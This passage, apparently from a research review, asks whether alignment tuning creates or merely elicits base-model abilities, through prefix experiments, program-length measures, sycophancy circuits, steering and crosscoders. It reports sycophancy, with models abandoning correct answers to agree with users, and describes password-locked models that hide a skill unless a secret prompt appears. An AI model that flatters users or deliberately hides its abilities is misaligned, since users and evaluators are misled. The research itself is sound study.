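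The gain for Llama-2 was more even. The pair beat the small aligned model on all 11 tests, and the average gain without the last-letter puzzle was still 13.8 points. The gain was 16.5 points on MMLU and 20.7 on GSM8K.

The remaining gain shows that the large base model contributes something the small aligned model lacks, most plausibly knowledge and more reliable calculation. This is evidence that models learn some abilities before alignment tuning. But it doesn't show that the base model could have organised the answer by itself, and some of the gain may come from combining two models with different weaknesses.

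Another method, proxy tuning, comes closer to isolating what alignment tuning added. It adjusts the large base model's predictions using the difference between a small aligned model's predictions and those of the same small model before alignment. This cancels much of what the small model had learned before alignment. In tests by Fei and colleagues with 200 questions per benchmark, proxy tuning averaged 53.2% for Llama-2, 61.2% for Gemma-2 and 36.3% for OLMo. These scores are about 11, 6 and 5 points above the small aligned models' averages, but the comparison is rough because those averages come from the larger sets of questions. The difference in predictions also includes any maths the small model learned during alignment tuning.

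### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the same idea to whole tasks. They call the length C of the shortest program that does a task its task complexity, and define the information that a model θ contains about a task T at score δ as the amount by which access to the model shortens that program:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

No one can compute either term exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. But any working program gives an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ), so the researchers built many programs and kept the ones that reached a given score with the fewest bits. The model and standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

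The programs are of three kinds. Some add a prompt with worked examples, some fine-tune the model on a few training examples when they run, and others add a small set of trained weights. The programs store prompts and training examples in compressed form, using arithmetic coding based on the model's own predictions. A token with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, as in the count for nudging words, so text that the model already expects takes almost no bits.

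The tests included GSM8K and IFEval, a set of instructions whose results software can check. The models had finished only the first stage of pre-training, before mid-training:

| Pre-trained model | Test | Program length | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2 |
| Olmo-3-32B | GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 625 kilobytes | 67.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | IFEval | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5 |
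| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4 |

With an empty prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program, about the length of a short paragraph, was enough to make the largest model, Olmo-3-32B, solve most of the problems. An answer key for 1,000 problems with answers below 1,000 would take more than twice that space and would not help with any other problem. This is strong evidence that most of what Olmo-3-32B needs for school maths was already in its weights after pre-training.

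SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, needed a program about as large as the model itself (at two bytes per weight) to reach its best score. A program of that size can replace the model's weights entirely, so the result provides little evidence about what the original weights contained.

After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes barely improved the performance of SmolLM3-3B or Olmo-3-7B. For Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, post-training reduced the program length needed by a factor of about 500. SmolLM3-3B's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training lets a short program reach it. But both models had seen training data for GSM8K and IFEval during post-training, which could explain part of the change.

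Mid-training may also shorten the program. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Olmo-3-7B, which had been through mid-training, scored 85.9% on GSM8K with a two-token opening. The two teams used different prompts, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test that opening, so a very short program may have existed earlier in training. Still, the difference between a few dozen bits and hundreds of kilobytes is large.

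The program-length measure addresses two earlier criticisms. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores keep improving as fine-tuning data grow, which is consistent with the measure because a higher target score may need a longer program. Chen and colleagues counted as superficial whatever a new final layer could reproduce. But for Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so failing this test doesn't show that a task needs a lot of new information.

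Task complexity also handles the refusal example. A program receives only the request, so one that types "I'm sorry" only for harmful requests must include a way to recognise them, which adds to its measured length. But the measure does not include the effort of finding the program. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard even for a single question and answer, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. A behaviour can therefore require only a few hundred bits of program and still be very difficult to find.

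### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice sends Bob the answers to a series of questions, one at a time, and both update their copies after each answer. An answer that the model expected takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. If ℓ is this cost and θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on example i, the excess description length is

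EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L(θ*)

The sum runs over the n training examples, and L(θ*) is the average code length of a new answer under the final model. The difference is the part of the message that made the model better at predicting new answers.

Suppose encoding an answer takes 3 bits before the model has learned the task and 0.5 bits afterwards. A model that only has to learn which of its abilities to use might do so after 10 examples. Its EDL is then 10 × 2.5, or 25 bits, however many examples follow, so the average falls from 0.25 bits per example in a training set of 100 to 0.025 in a set of 1,000. A model that has to learn the ability from scratch might need 600 examples. After 100 it has learned nothing and its EDL is zero. After 600 its EDL is 1,500 bits, or 2.5 per example, and only then does the average start to fall.

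Donoway and colleagues propose using EDL to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. When training elicits a capability, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, and total EDL is small compared with the improvement. EDL per example may rise at first when training teaches a capability, and the total is large. They use five toy models to explain this pattern and its exceptions.

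- If the answers are random, the model can memorise them but cannot predict new ones, so EDL is about zero.
- If the model is choosing among rules it already knows, one example can settle the matter. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single answer shows which.
- If a rule applies to only some questions, it counts in proportion to how common they are. A rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of questions improves the average by 0.02 bits.
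- If a task requires many separate concepts, the model must meet all of them before it can answer reliably. With 100 equally common concepts, that takes about 520 examples on average, and the information gained per example rises as the model nears full coverage.
- If a task requires both a format and an ability, the model learns the format first. This can look like eliciting, so the researchers suggest scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer.

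The example about choosing a rule is closest to what an opening like "Okay" seems to do. Donoway and colleagues overstate the point slightly when they write that a label can share more information with the underlying rule than the label's own entropy. A yes-or-no answer can convey at most 1 bit on average, though an unexpected answer can convey more. If only one of 1,000 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then "yes" conveys about 10 bits.

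Uncommon questions matter for safety work because a model might acquire a dangerous ability that matters for one request in 10,000, and the average would hardly change.

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments with Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. When they taught a model multiplication in one notation first, learning a related task took 10 to 100 times less information. This supports EDL because the researchers knew the model already had the ability, having taught it themselves. However, EDL depends on the training method and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. A prefix changes no weights, so it has no EDL. One could fine-tune a base model with and without a fixed prefix and compare the two. If the prefix had already brought out the ability, the model should absorb much less information when fine-tuned with it.

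### What a prefix cannot make a transformer do

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that prefixes have limited influence on a model. They study prefix-tuning, which places trained lists of numbers before the text at every layer of the model. Prefix-tuning is more powerful than typing words before a question, so the limits also apply to ordinary prompts. These limits matter because if prefixes could reprogram a model completely, a successful one would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

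In a transformer, each position in the text divides its attention among the positions it can read. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share that position i gives to position j without a prefix. If a one-token prefix receives a share αᵢ, the rest shrinks evenly:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "bowl" and 10% to "the". If a prefix takes half, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, but "salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl". The attention layer's output changes from tᵢ to

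t′ᵢ = αᵢ Ws + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

where s is the prefix's list of numbers and W is a matrix of fixed weights. The prefix therefore pushes the output in a direction that doesn't depend on the text, and the text affects only how hard it pushes. Fine-tuning can change both the attention and the direction.

Petrov and colleagues tested prefixes on a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but a trained prefix did not. With the prefix, the model turned a list containing two zeros and a single 3 into three zeros, a 1 and a run of threes. The researchers conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but may be unable to teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

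*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a similar limit in a much simpler setting. If a model is trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, no prefix can make it an optimal predictor for a coin known to have one of two biases.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both are equally likely. The best prediction for the next flip is 68% heads after one head and 80% after ten heads in a row. A model trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, instead predicts (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which gives 67% and 92%. Adding a prefix of two heads and two tails improves the prediction after ten heads, lowering it to 81%, but worsens the prediction after one head, lowering it to 57%. Both predictions fall because the prefix changes the counts but not the formula the model applies to them.

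These limits are less strict for real models than they seem. The attention result holds exactly for a single layer whose input hasn't changed, but a prefix alters the first layer's output, so later layers may attend differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Petrov and colleagues also construct special transformers in which a single trained prefix position can encode an answer to every possible one-token question.

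With a vocabulary of ten ordinary tokens, there are ten possible one-token prompts but 10¹⁰ ways to assign one-token answers to the ten possible one-token questions. One-token prompts therefore can't elicit most of these assignments, whatever the model's weights.

An opening such as "Okay" also differs from these prefixes because it comes after the question, so in a model that reads from left to right it can't affect how the model processes the question. But in the deeper layers its representation depends on the question, so it need not push every answer in the same direction. It also leads the model to write new text, which later tokens can attend to, so a limit on its effect at one step doesn't rule out a large effect over hundreds of steps.

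The same caution applies to a theorem by Yu and colleagues, which shows that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the model's average loss per token on that answer. This is compatible with the success of two-token openings, because a small change in the average can mean a large change in the probability of the whole answer. If an opening makes the first word of a 1,000-token solution 1,000 times more likely, the whole solution also becomes 1,000 times more likely, but the average loss changes by only 0.01 bits per token. The theorem also concerns one particular text, whereas any working that reaches the right number counts as correct on a maths test.

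Yu and colleagues show that when a prompt is far longer than the answer, a model may give nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Even long prompts such as URIAL are much shorter than this result requires, so the result doesn't explain why OLMo refused harmless questions when its prompt included URIAL's example of a refusal.

The theory modestly supports the view that short prefixes reveal existing abilities, because a few fixed tokens can't describe a procedure in much detail and have limited influence on the model's computation. The theorems don't show that any particular ability was already present, since the model may be combining simpler skills in a new way.

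### When failure misleads

A base model may also have an ability that a test fails to bring out. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with aligned models from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other repeated games. The prompt ended with a data record cut off just before the decision, and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject".

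With this prompt, the base models predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When the researchers replaced the data record with a looser ending, the base models' total probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, too low for a reliable comparison. The weights were the same, but anyone who had used only the looser prompt might have concluded that the base models could not do the task.

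Rescaling the probabilities of the decision words to total 100% can hide how unlikely the model was to produce any of them. If a model gives "accept" 4% and "reject" 2%, rescaling makes them 67% and 33%, although their combined probability was only 6%. Shapira and colleagues therefore left out any pair of models in which either gave the decision words a combined probability below 80% on average.

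The unfinished record is a fixed prefix that supplies the format but doesn't indicate whether a particular person accepted the offer, so the result is good evidence of what the base models had learned. The base models also kept their lead, by about five to one, when both models received the aligned model's chat template. But the aligned models won 57 comparisons to 14 in games that people played only once, so the base models are not better at predicting people in general.

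Researchers seldom know what a base model can do, so they can't easily tell how often a search for prefixes misses an ability. They can instead build a model whose ability they know. A password-locked model is trained to use a skill when the prompt contains a secret password and to perform badly otherwise. Researchers can try their usual prefixes without the password and count how often those prefixes recover the skill.

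A password also shows why the number of bits in a prefix is not enough to tell how much of the behaviour the prefix supplies. Three tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 50 bits, but contain no information about how to do arithmetic. If those tokens make a model solve sums, the skill was already in the model. But a search through a few hundred common openings has almost no chance of finding the password, so a failed search would be very weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

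Wang and colleagues came close to this design when they retrained an Olmo model to solve problems after "Chicken" but not after "Okay". But models deliberately trained to show a skill only after a certain prefix may be a poor guide to ordinary base models. The trained models have the whole skill and need only the right prefix to use it, while an untuned model may have only part of a skill, or may use it unreliably.

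### Controls for a prefix experiment

A sound experiment needs controls against both kinds of mistake:

1. Choose the prefix on separate questions, fix it before the test, and report how many candidates the search tried. This limits both luck and the information that the prefix can carry about individual questions.
2. Test other prefixes of the same length, including random tokens, a fluent opening in a different style and a misleading one.
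3. Include cases in which the behaviour would be wrong, such as harmless requests in a test of refusals.
4. Give the aligned model the same prefix, stopping rule and scoring method as the base model, and score only the text that each model writes itself.
5. When a second model supplies words, report its score alone. Then repeat the test with its base version, and with words that it inserted for a different question. If words meant for another question help just as much, they were probably supplying style.
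6. Run the same search on a network with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a trained prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still apparently learn which answer was most common. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got an untrained Olmo-3-7B to 26.6% on IFEval but only 1.1% on GSM8K, so a moderate score means much more on GSM8K.
7. Sample the base model many times without a prefix, to see whether the behaviour appears when no one supplies any of it.
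8. Before treating a failure as evidence of absence, try several formats and check that the search can recover a skill from a password-locked model.

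## Was the mechanism in the network before alignment tuning?

In the cases researchers have examined, some of the components behind an aligned model's behaviour already existed in its base model, and alignment tuning changed when and how strongly they act. Tuning also seems to add some features that the base model lacked. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and much of it from fairly small models.

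Tests of a model's output can't show whether the mechanism existed before alignment tuning, because different computations can produce the same text. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's mistake after a friendly prefix, and its aligned version does so without one. Both models may use the same components, or the base model may be continuing the tone of the prefix while the aligned model uses a mechanism that tuning created. A base model that fails to show the behavior may still contain the right components but never have received the input that activates them.

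### Probes, directions and copying

At each token, every layer of a transformer reads the activations and adds to them. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to change its answer. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

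The simplest probes use a direction, which researchers compute from two groups of cases, as with the refusal direction described earlier. Adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs is called steering. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another run, or from another model. If the output changes, the new activations contain information that affects it. But activations contain the results of all earlier processing, so if a base model behaves well after receiving an aligned model's activations, the behaviour may come from the aligned model's processing rather than the base model's own.

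Copying a component's weights into another model moves the component itself, which then operates on inputs from the receiving model. The method therefore tests whether the difference between the two models lies in that component.

### Giving in to a user's suggestion

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user writes something like "I think the answer is B". This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers often blame it on alignment tuning, since people who rate answers may prefer those that agree with them. Two studies from July and October 2026, with three authors in common, appear to disagree about whether tuning is the cause.

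In the July study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the base and aligned versions of five models on multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. The cues included a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, examples with wrong labels, and an invented earlier answer attributed to the model.

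The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model switched to the wrong answer suggested by the cue, calculated from the paper's counts. It includes only questions the model answered correctly without the cue, and excludes those where the cue moved it to a different wrong answer.

| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 49.8 |
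| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4 | 23.6 |

Every model except Qwen gave in far more often after tuning. Alibaba used earlier aligned models to filter Qwen2.5's pre-training data and to write some of it, and the team suggests this may explain the exception.

Most of the base models gave in too rarely to provide examples for a probe, so the team used labels from the aligned models. They showed each base model the same prompts its aligned version had seen, and looked for a direction in the base model's activations that separated the questions on which the aligned model had given in from those on which it had resisted. As a control, they repeated the test without the cue, because aligned models might simply give in on harder questions.

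In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the base model's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 on average. In the aligned models, AUROC was 0.20 to 0.31 above that of a random direction. The base and aligned directions were also dissimilar, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. By comparison, when directions for the same kind of cue were computed from different sets of questions in the aligned Llama, their cosines were often around 0.5.

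Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold and reorients it into a direction that affects the model's answers. Subtracting this direction restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where an aligned model had given in, compared with under 5% when they subtracted a random direction.

The contrast is weaker when the cue is the user's suggestion. The base models' AUROC averaged 0.70 with that cue and 0.54 without it, compared with 0.83 in the aligned models. The other kinds of cue left almost no trace in the base models, which lowered the average. The threefold to fivefold figure may also be too high, because the effect of question difficulty was subtracted from the base models' score but not from the aligned models' score.

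Because the labels are borrowed from the aligned model, a weak result also wouldn't rule out a working mechanism in the base model. The base model might give in readily but on different questions, in which case the probe would find little even if the mechanism worked fully.

### The attention heads responsible

In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*) looked for the attention heads that make models change correct answers in response to a cue. They ran an aligned model on a question with a cue, but replaced one head's output at the final token with that head's output on the same question without the cue. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped the cue change it.

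Replacing the eight most effective heads reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in aligned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The same few heads accounted for most of the effect of all four kinds of cue tested. The mechanism was more spread out in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where replacing eight heads reversed only 44%.

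To check whether tuning had created these heads, the team copied the query and output weights of six of them from base models into aligned ones. Query weights determine what a head attends to, and output weights determine what it adds to the activations. If tuning had taught these heads to follow cues, the base weights should have made the aligned models more resistant to them.

They barely changed its behaviour. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, chose the suggested answer on 80% of the test items before the copy and on 81% to 82% after it. An aligned Gemma model went from 100% to between 95% and 99%. (The test used questions on which it had already given in, so it started at 100%.)

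A negative result like this means little unless copying weights can change behaviour at all, so the team tested this by copying the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned model into the Llama base model. In chat format, the base model then chose the suggested answer 90% of the time, up from 21%, and its accuracy without a cue rose from 3% to 72%. The early layers therefore hold much of what fine-tuning changed, possibly including how to read a chat.

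These results suggest that the heads could already perform their function before tuning. They don't show that the base model used the heads in the same way, because the copied heads still received their input from tuned layers. The heads may also have a more general function than making the model give in to users. Gupta and colleagues note that they may overlap with the heads any model needs to select the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

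On open questions, replacing the heads' output reversed only 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama. The Llama result was barely higher than that of the best random set of heads. A shared component in multiple-choice tests is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism for sycophancy in general.

### How much does prompt format explain?

The July study gave base models the same prompts as the aligned models, including the chat template markers. This keeps the text constant but puts base models in a format many of them handle badly. In the October tests, four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in chat format without any cue. Those four had few correct answers that a cue could make them abandon, whether because they didn't know the answers or didn't produce them.

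The October study therefore tested both versions of each model in plain text as well. The prompt ended with a marker for the answer, which was in effect a fixed, neutral prefix. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave in to the cue, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without it.

| Model | Base, chat | Aligned, chat | Base, plain text | Aligned, plain text |
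|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-2-7b | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |

In chat format, the two studies agree closely. Llama's base model almost never gave in, while its aligned version gave in nearly half the time. In plain text, the base model gave in on three-quarters of the questions, more often than its aligned version. The format therefore explains the apparent effect of tuning on behaviour in Llama and Gemma-2-9b.

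It explains most of the effect in OLMo, where the gap between the base and aligned models shrinks from 58 points to 10. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant when the team scored the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. Mistral was not part of this comparison, so its July result could have another cause.

Qwen-2.5-7b was the exception in the July study because its base model could also answer in chat format, which fits the suggestion that its training data contained text from aligned models. In plain text it looks ordinary, and its base model gave in less often than those of Llama and Gemma.

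The October team suggests that format may also explain why comparisons of activations seem to show that tuning built the mechanism. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by repeating the July probe in plain text. Base models give in often enough in plain text that researchers could label each model's own mistakes, compute a direction from them, and compare it with the aligned direction.

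A little direct evidence comes from base models tested in plain text. Resetting the most effective attention layer in each model to its output without the cue removed an average of 51% of the changed answers in base models and 54% in aligned ones. That layer was the same before and after tuning in three of five models. With so few models, these results only modestly support a shared mechanism.

Both conclusions can be true. The same heads can exist before and after tuning but receive different inputs from the layers around them, which would produce different directions in the activations. "Shaped by alignment tuning" fairly describes how these models behave in a chat, but not where the heads came from.

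### What makes the heads act in a chat

A small amount of tuning is enough to make a base model follow misleading cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. They then tested it on items chosen because an aligned Llama had followed the cue on them. The model chose the suggested answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the version trained on the full set of 939,000 examples.

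Replacing the output of the eight heads found in aligned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the new model's changed answers. Even 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on behaviour. Learning to answer in a chat seems to be enough for the tendency to appear, without any training that rewards agreement.

A prompt can produce part of the same effect without training. The researchers placed eight generic dialogue turns before the question and compared this prompt with the same text without chat roles. On 41 items that the Llama base model answered correctly after either prompt, it gave in on 46% after the dialogue and on none after the text without roles. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data and the 41 items came from only 11 questions.

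This experiment is directly relevant to the debate about prefixes because it examines the inside of a base model as a prompt changes its behaviour. On a larger set, replacing the output of six heads reversed 53% of the answer changes that the dialogue caused, while replacing random sets of heads reversed at most 7%. The team had identified the six heads in an aligned Llama, but the effect also depended on them in a base model whose weights had not changed.

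The team also reproduced the behaviour by steering the base model. They subtracted the base model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to the base model at one layer. The steered model chose the suggested answer on 87% of items, compared with 18% for a random direction. Since the steering direction came partly from the fine-tuned model, adding it may have given the base model some of what the fine-tuned model learned in tuning.

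A direction computed from the base model alone avoids that problem. The team computed it by subtracting the model's activations without the eight dialogue turns from its activations with them. Adding this difference raised the rate to 62%. Suitable text can therefore move a base model a good part of the way towards the tuned behaviour.

Later training can strengthen the tendency. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues raised the probability of the suggested answer more after the final reinforcement learning stage than after the preceding DPO stage. In two model families, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between these versions moved each version 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's sensitivity to suggested answers. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how strongly the models attend to information that the mechanism uses.

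### Copying an aligned model's activations

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations from an aligned model directly into its base model. The experiment used one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and 80 prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each prompt x, Chaudhury measured the margin

Δ log p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. A larger margin means that the model favours the preferred answer more strongly.

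Replacing the base model's activations at a single layer with the aligned model's raised the margin, mainly in the middle of the network. Random noise had almost no effect, and copying activations from the base model into the aligned one also did very little. Chaudhury then compressed the aligned activations at one layer to their four largest components. These raised the margin by 161.6 on average, about as much as the full activations did (160.3). Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a small part of a few middle layers.

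The result shows that the base model's later layers can use the aligned model's activations. This is some evidence that the two models share mechanisms, since those layers probably couldn't use activations from an unrelated network. But the aligned model has already processed the question and answer before its activations reach the base model. Like nudging, the method gives the base model some of an aligned model's computation, so it doesn't show that the base model could have produced those activations itself.

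The weak effect of the last layers is also hard to interpret. If a patch replaces everything a layer passes on, replacing the final layer's output should almost reproduce the aligned model's predictions, so the method may have replaced only part of the output. The experiment measured the probabilities of answers written in advance, so it doesn't show how the patched model would behave in a conversation.

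### Steering base models towards reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to recreate what reasoning training adds by steering the base model. They worked with nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length:

1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, using patterns in its activations. The categories correspond to steps in reasoning, such as checking a result.
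2. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to produce the thinking model's next token.
3. The base model then wrote solutions to new problems, with the thinking model running alongside. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model.

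The researchers measured how much of the improvement this combination, the hybrid, recovered:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

Recovery averaged about 76% over three maths tests for the four thinking models trained only by reinforcement learning, with steering applied to roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, the paper's average is 11%. That average appears to include a model that later went through reinforcement learning as well, since the other four average 8.5%.

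Three of the thinking models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easier to compare. These are their results on MATH-500, in percent:

| Thinking model and its training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill (a stronger model's solutions) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 |
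| QwQ (worked solutions, then reinforcement learning) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 | 22.7 |

The hybrid recovered four times as much of the gap for the model trained only by reinforcement learning as for the distilled models, with about half as much steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, adds or changes the steps. This agrees with earlier findings that distillation can add new ways of reasoning. But the researchers acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at finding suitable vectors for the distilled models.

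Control tests on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning show that both the vectors and their timing matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on average. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The controls also show how much the hybrid depends on the thinking model, which processes every token and determines when to intervene and with which vector. Under the earlier criteria, a behaviour is present in a model only if the model produces it in the right cases. The experiment suggests that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but the thinking model determines when it does so.

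Judging by a count of bits, the interventions could in principle contain the answers, although the researchers argue that there are too few of them. Each choice among 15 vectors carries up to 3.9 bits, so steering 120 tokens in a 1,000-token solution could carry about 470 bits, far more than a typical numerical answer needs. A handful of fixed vectors probably doesn't encode answers this way, but their small number doesn't rule out substantial help.

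The vectors also came partly from the thinking model, because the researchers trained them to reproduce its next tokens. A stricter test would find the vectors in the base model's own solutions and choose when to apply them with a classifier that uses only the base model's activations. All four base models in the reinforcement learning pairs are also Qwen2.5 models, so they may have learned some of the steps from text that aligned models wrote.

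### Features that appear only after tuning

Most of these experiments start from something an aligned model does and look for it in the base model. Another approach is to compare the two models' activations and look for features that only the aligned model has. A crosscoder, a small network trained for this purpose, breaks both models' activations into a shared list of features. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the aligned model, and the length of each direction shows how much that model uses the feature.

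Researchers compare the lengths with a score from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A feature scores 0.5 if both models use it equally and 1 if only the chat model uses it. A feature whose direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.95, and researchers class it as "chat-only".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this score can be badly misleading. They applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2b, and the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but many of them were also present in the base model.

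The error comes from how researchers train the crosscoder. The standard method penalises long directions to keep the crosscoder's descriptions simple. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, training may shrink the feature's direction in that model to zero. The crosscoder may also describe a concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model, so a concept that both models share looks new to the chat model.

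To detect these errors, the team measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. A feature that explains them well can't be exclusive to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that kept only the most active features at each step instead of using the penalty, which largely avoided both problems.

The improved version still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions addressed to the model, and different reasons to refuse a request. These features helped explain differences between the two models' predictions, so they did more than describe patterns in the activations. They are evidence against the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which tuning only selects from what the base model already contains.

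*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes another change that makes crosscoders better at finding features that only one model has. It compares models with different architectures, so it doesn't test how many features alignment tuning adds.

A new feature may still depend on older abilities. For example, one that detects false information could combine facts from pre-training with a new signal that the assistant should correct the user. Some chat-specific features involve chat template markers, which a base model is unlikely to represent.

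In the earlier experiments on a larger Gemma 2 model, a direction taken from the base version could control refusals in the aligned version. Tuning may have added more specific triggers to a refusal mechanism that the base model already had.
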